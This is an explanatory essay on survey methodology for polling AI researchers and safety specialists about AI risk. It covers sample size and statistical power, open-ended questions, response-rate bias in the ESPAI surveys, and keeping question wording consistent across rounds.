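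Surveys of AI safety specialists are far too small for this test. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders published answers from 59 people, which would leave about 30 per version if the sample were split in two. If the true shares choosing "no estimate" were 20 and 10 percent, that would be about 6 people in one half and 3 in the other, and the test would detect the difference less than one time in five. Detecting even a drop from 20 percent to zero would take slightly more than 30 people per half. With 30 per half, the observed gap must also be larger than 10 points to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true difference of 10 points.

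Somewhat larger expert surveys would still be too small to detect the fall reliably. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Splitting them between two versions would leave about 55 people per version and a one in three chance of detecting the fall. Splitting the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* would leave 136 per version and raise that chance to about 64 percent.

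It is more practical to test the formats on machine learning researchers, since there are enough of them, and then use the better version with safety specialists. This assumes both groups react to the format in the same way. Specialists may find numeric answers easier because they discuss numbers more often, so the designer should at least repeat the think-aloud interviews with a few specialists.

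### What an open question measures

A designer can also leave out the answer options and let people write what they like. This can be a good way to learn which subjects a questionnaire should cover, but the results are easy to misread as probabilities.

In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of the answers, malicious use in 10.6 percent, misuse in 9.9 percent and misinformation in 8.8 percent.

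This result is compatible with ESPAI's 2024 round, although the two seem to conflict. In that round, 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of at least 10 percent. The same researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation, because she sees it every day and is certain that it does harm. Portfolio makes the same point and adds that the two surveys had different samples and methods.

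The figures for misinformation show the problem most clearly. In ESPAI, 83 percent of respondents thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but fewer than 9 percent of the open answers mentioned misinformation. Researchers could name only one main worry in the open answers, and most named another, so the low figure doesn't mean that most AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation.

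O'Donovan and colleagues are right that ESPAI's wording makes everyone consider extinction, even those who wouldn't have thought of it, and their own question avoids this. But they go too far when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. The survey didn't define the term, so this result is hard to interpret, but the respondents as a group don't seem to have ruled out very powerful AI.

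The 3 percent also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were separate categories, whereas ESPAI's question combines disempowerment with extinction. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers, since one answer can count in several categories. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that the 3 percent figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

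Open questions take more work from both respondents and researchers. About 13 percent of the people in the final dataset left this one blank. The team first tried to group the answers with software, found the result unhelpful, and then read them all. A designer who wants both kinds of information should ask the open question first, so that the list of options doesn't influence what people write.

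### Who is invited and who replies

Even with good questions, the results describe only the people who answered. Surveys calculate response rates differently, so the rates may not be directly comparable.

| Survey | Invitations | Reported response rate | Used in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 15 percent (answered at least one question) | 15 percent |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 10 percent (replied) | 8 percent |
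| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 7.6 percent (started the survey) | 4 percent |

AI Impacts contrasts the 15 percent response rate of its 2023 survey, ESPAI, with 4 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 15 percent includes people who answered only one question, while the 4 percent leaves out a fifth of those who finished. Counting everyone who finished, the rates are about 14 and 5 percent. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, probably because AI Impacts offered $50 and sent many reminders. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and sent two reminders.

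A low response rate can bias a survey's results, but only if people with different views reply at different rates. Suppose researchers who put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more had been twice as likely as everyone else to answer ESPAI in 2024. They would then make up 34 percent of the people invited, compared with 51 percent of those who answered.

A factor of two seems too large, since the invitation didn't mention risk. Among groups that AI Impacts could identify in 2023, women replied at 66 percent of the average rate and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69 percent. Opinions are harder to check than citations, because nobody knows what nonrespondents think. Scientific American reports one case in which Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he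 thought many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk.

According to AI Impacts, about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which limits how many could have done as Dietterich did. If all of them had answered and put the risk below 10 percent, the 2023 share at or above that level would have fallen from 47 percent to 40. This calculation doesn't cover people who never opened the survey. They knew only that it was about the future of AI progress, so their absence is more likely to bias the sample towards people who find that subject exciting. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make forecast dates too early.

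The fall in ESPAI's response rate from 15 to 10 percent also affects comparisons between rounds. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of answers at or above 10 percent rose by about four percentage points across the three versions of the extinction question. That rise could have occurred without anyone changing their mind if concerned researchers had become only about 17 percent more likely to reply, relative to the rest.

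The February 2026 survey of safety leaders has a different problem, self-selection, which its organisers note. Its respondents were attending a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, and most people who go to such a meeting already think the risk is serious. They gave a median 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. This result is useful for learning what that community believes, but it wouldn't have been an estimate of what AI researchers think even if everyone at the meeting had replied. A survey of safety specialists about the incident count should name the group in its headline result and say how the designer found them.

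### Keeping the wording the same in later rounds

When a survey repeats a question, the answers can change because opinions changed, because the wording changed or because different people replied. Keeping the wording the same and surveying the same people rule out the last two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues did both in 2019. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. These 49 saw the 2016 definition of human-level AI again, which covers every task. New respondents saw a definition under which machines can do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Those of the 49 who saw the fixed-years version also got the old list of 10, 20 and 40 years, while new respondents got 10, 20 and 50.

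| Group | 50 percent date in 2016 | 50 percent date in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Same 49 people, same definition | 2062 | 2076 |
| Different people, new definition | 2058 | 2060 |

If the 49 had seen the new definition, nobody could have told whether the 14-year shift came from a change of mind or from the wording. The comparison in the bottom row has this weakness. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of stable opinion, and they may be right. But the new definition describes an easier goal, so people with unchanged views should have given an earlier date. Researchers may have become more cautious between 2016 and 2019, and the easier definition may have hidden the change.

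The shift among the 49 was not statistically significant, even though matching makes estimates of change more precise. If people's answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, 49 matched people give as precise an estimate of the average change as two separate groups of 98 people each. However, matching doesn't make the people who reply representative. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia made up 29 percent of nonrespondents in 2019 but only 14 percent of respondents, and in both surveys researchers with such degrees tended to expect human-level AI sooner. This may be why the 49 had already given a slightly later date than the full sample in 2016.

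If the designer repeats the incident question a year later with the same wording, the 2027 count will be a year closer and respondents will know more about it. Keeping 2027 shows how the same people revise the same forecast. Moving to 2028, with 2026 as the new baseline, keeps the forecast the same length but changes the starting number. After an unusually high 2026 count, more people might answer "lower" without having become more optimistic. It is best to keep the old question until the 2027 count is known and add the new one beside it.

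If a question turns out to be so unclear that it has to change, the designer should give the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half for one round. The difference between the halves shows how much the wording affects the answers, and analysts can take it into account in later results. Reliably detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share choosing "no estimate" again takes 200 to 290 people per version.
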